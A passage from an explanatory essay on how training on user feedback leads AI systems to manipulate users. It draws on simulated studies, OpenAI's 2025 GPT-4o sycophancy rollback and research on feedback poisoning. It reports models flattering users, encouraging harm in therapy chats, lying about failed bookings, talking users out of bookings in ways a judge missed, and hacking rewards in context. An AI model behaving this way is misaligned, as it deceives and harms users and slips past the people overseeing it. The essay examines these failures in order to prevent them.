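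A penalty based on the average shift can miss large shifts in a small group of users. If a system moves 2% of users by 50 points and leaves the rest alone, the average shift is only 1 point. Squaring that average gives a penalty of 1, while averaging each person's squared shift gives a penalty of 50. Only the second penalty would give the system much incentive to leave the vulnerable minority alone, and it requires a baseline for each person.

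Myopic training did not protect users in the therapy chats, where each conversation had a single answer and users rewarded harmful encouragement immediately. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to 10 steps, but training became unstable and did not produce much more harm than with horizons of one or two steps.

One remedy, adding ordinary safety data to the training, had little effect on the therapy chats, even when that data made up 75% of the total. A second, using another language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training, often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The judge missed this more often than it missed the lies, so the training continued to reward it.

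Williams and colleagues did not test a penalty on shifts or a path-specific objective. They consider it unclear whether either would be enough without unrealistic assumptions. They also used simulated users, partly because training a model this way on real people would be ethically questionable.

### What happened with GPT-4o

A few months later, a milder form of the problem appeared in a product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

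The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Several changes happened at once, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. But it fits the simulated results, in which rewarding users' approval also rewarded agreement.

How OpenAI chose the model also mattered. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it largely because the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests liked it. Choosing a model this way is ex-post optimization, and an A/B test can't distinguish a model that serves people better from one that is better at winning their approval.

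OpenAI's remedies were mostly changes to its review process. It added tests for flattery, promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and planned an extra round of testing with volunteers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This could discourage flattery that people come to regret. But as with clickbait and addiction, a longer horizon can also reward slower kinds of influence.

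### Models that keep learning from their users

OpenAI had retrained GPT-4o for each of five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, released in about a year. Williams and colleagues cite three other published accounts of companies that deploy a model, collect reactions and retrain it. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes repeated retraining on new batches of user feedback as common practice. Much less is documented about how often particular products are retrained this way, and with what objective.

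Repeated retraining also lets users steer the model. *LLM Hypnosis* reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from people with no special access is enough to make a model spread false information to other users. A developer who used that model as the baseline would anchor the next one to whatever those people had taught it.

Feedback can cause problems even without retraining. In *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Pan, Jones and colleagues found that language models can begin to pursue a goal in harmful ways during use, as they respond to the effects of their earlier outputs. The problem grew with more rounds of feedback, and neither better instructions nor larger models solved it. Pan and colleagues recommend testing models over more rounds before release. Context swapping during training wouldn't prevent this problem, because the model encounters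 the results of its own actions after training has ended.

None of these accounts of deployed systems mentions a penalty on the shift in users, a path-specific objective, a score based on people the model had not influenced, or competition between predictors. The closest method in common use penalizes a model for departing from the original model's answers, which limits its outputs but not their effects on users.

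Developers have begun to measure effects on real people, though. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) expands on tests published with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India talked with a model about public policy, finance or health, and the researchers measured changes in their beliefs and in decisions with real stakes. They also recorded how often the model used manipulative techniques, so they could examine which ones were associated with these changes. A penalty on induced shifts would need this kind of data, but the researchers used it to evaluate a model, not to train one.
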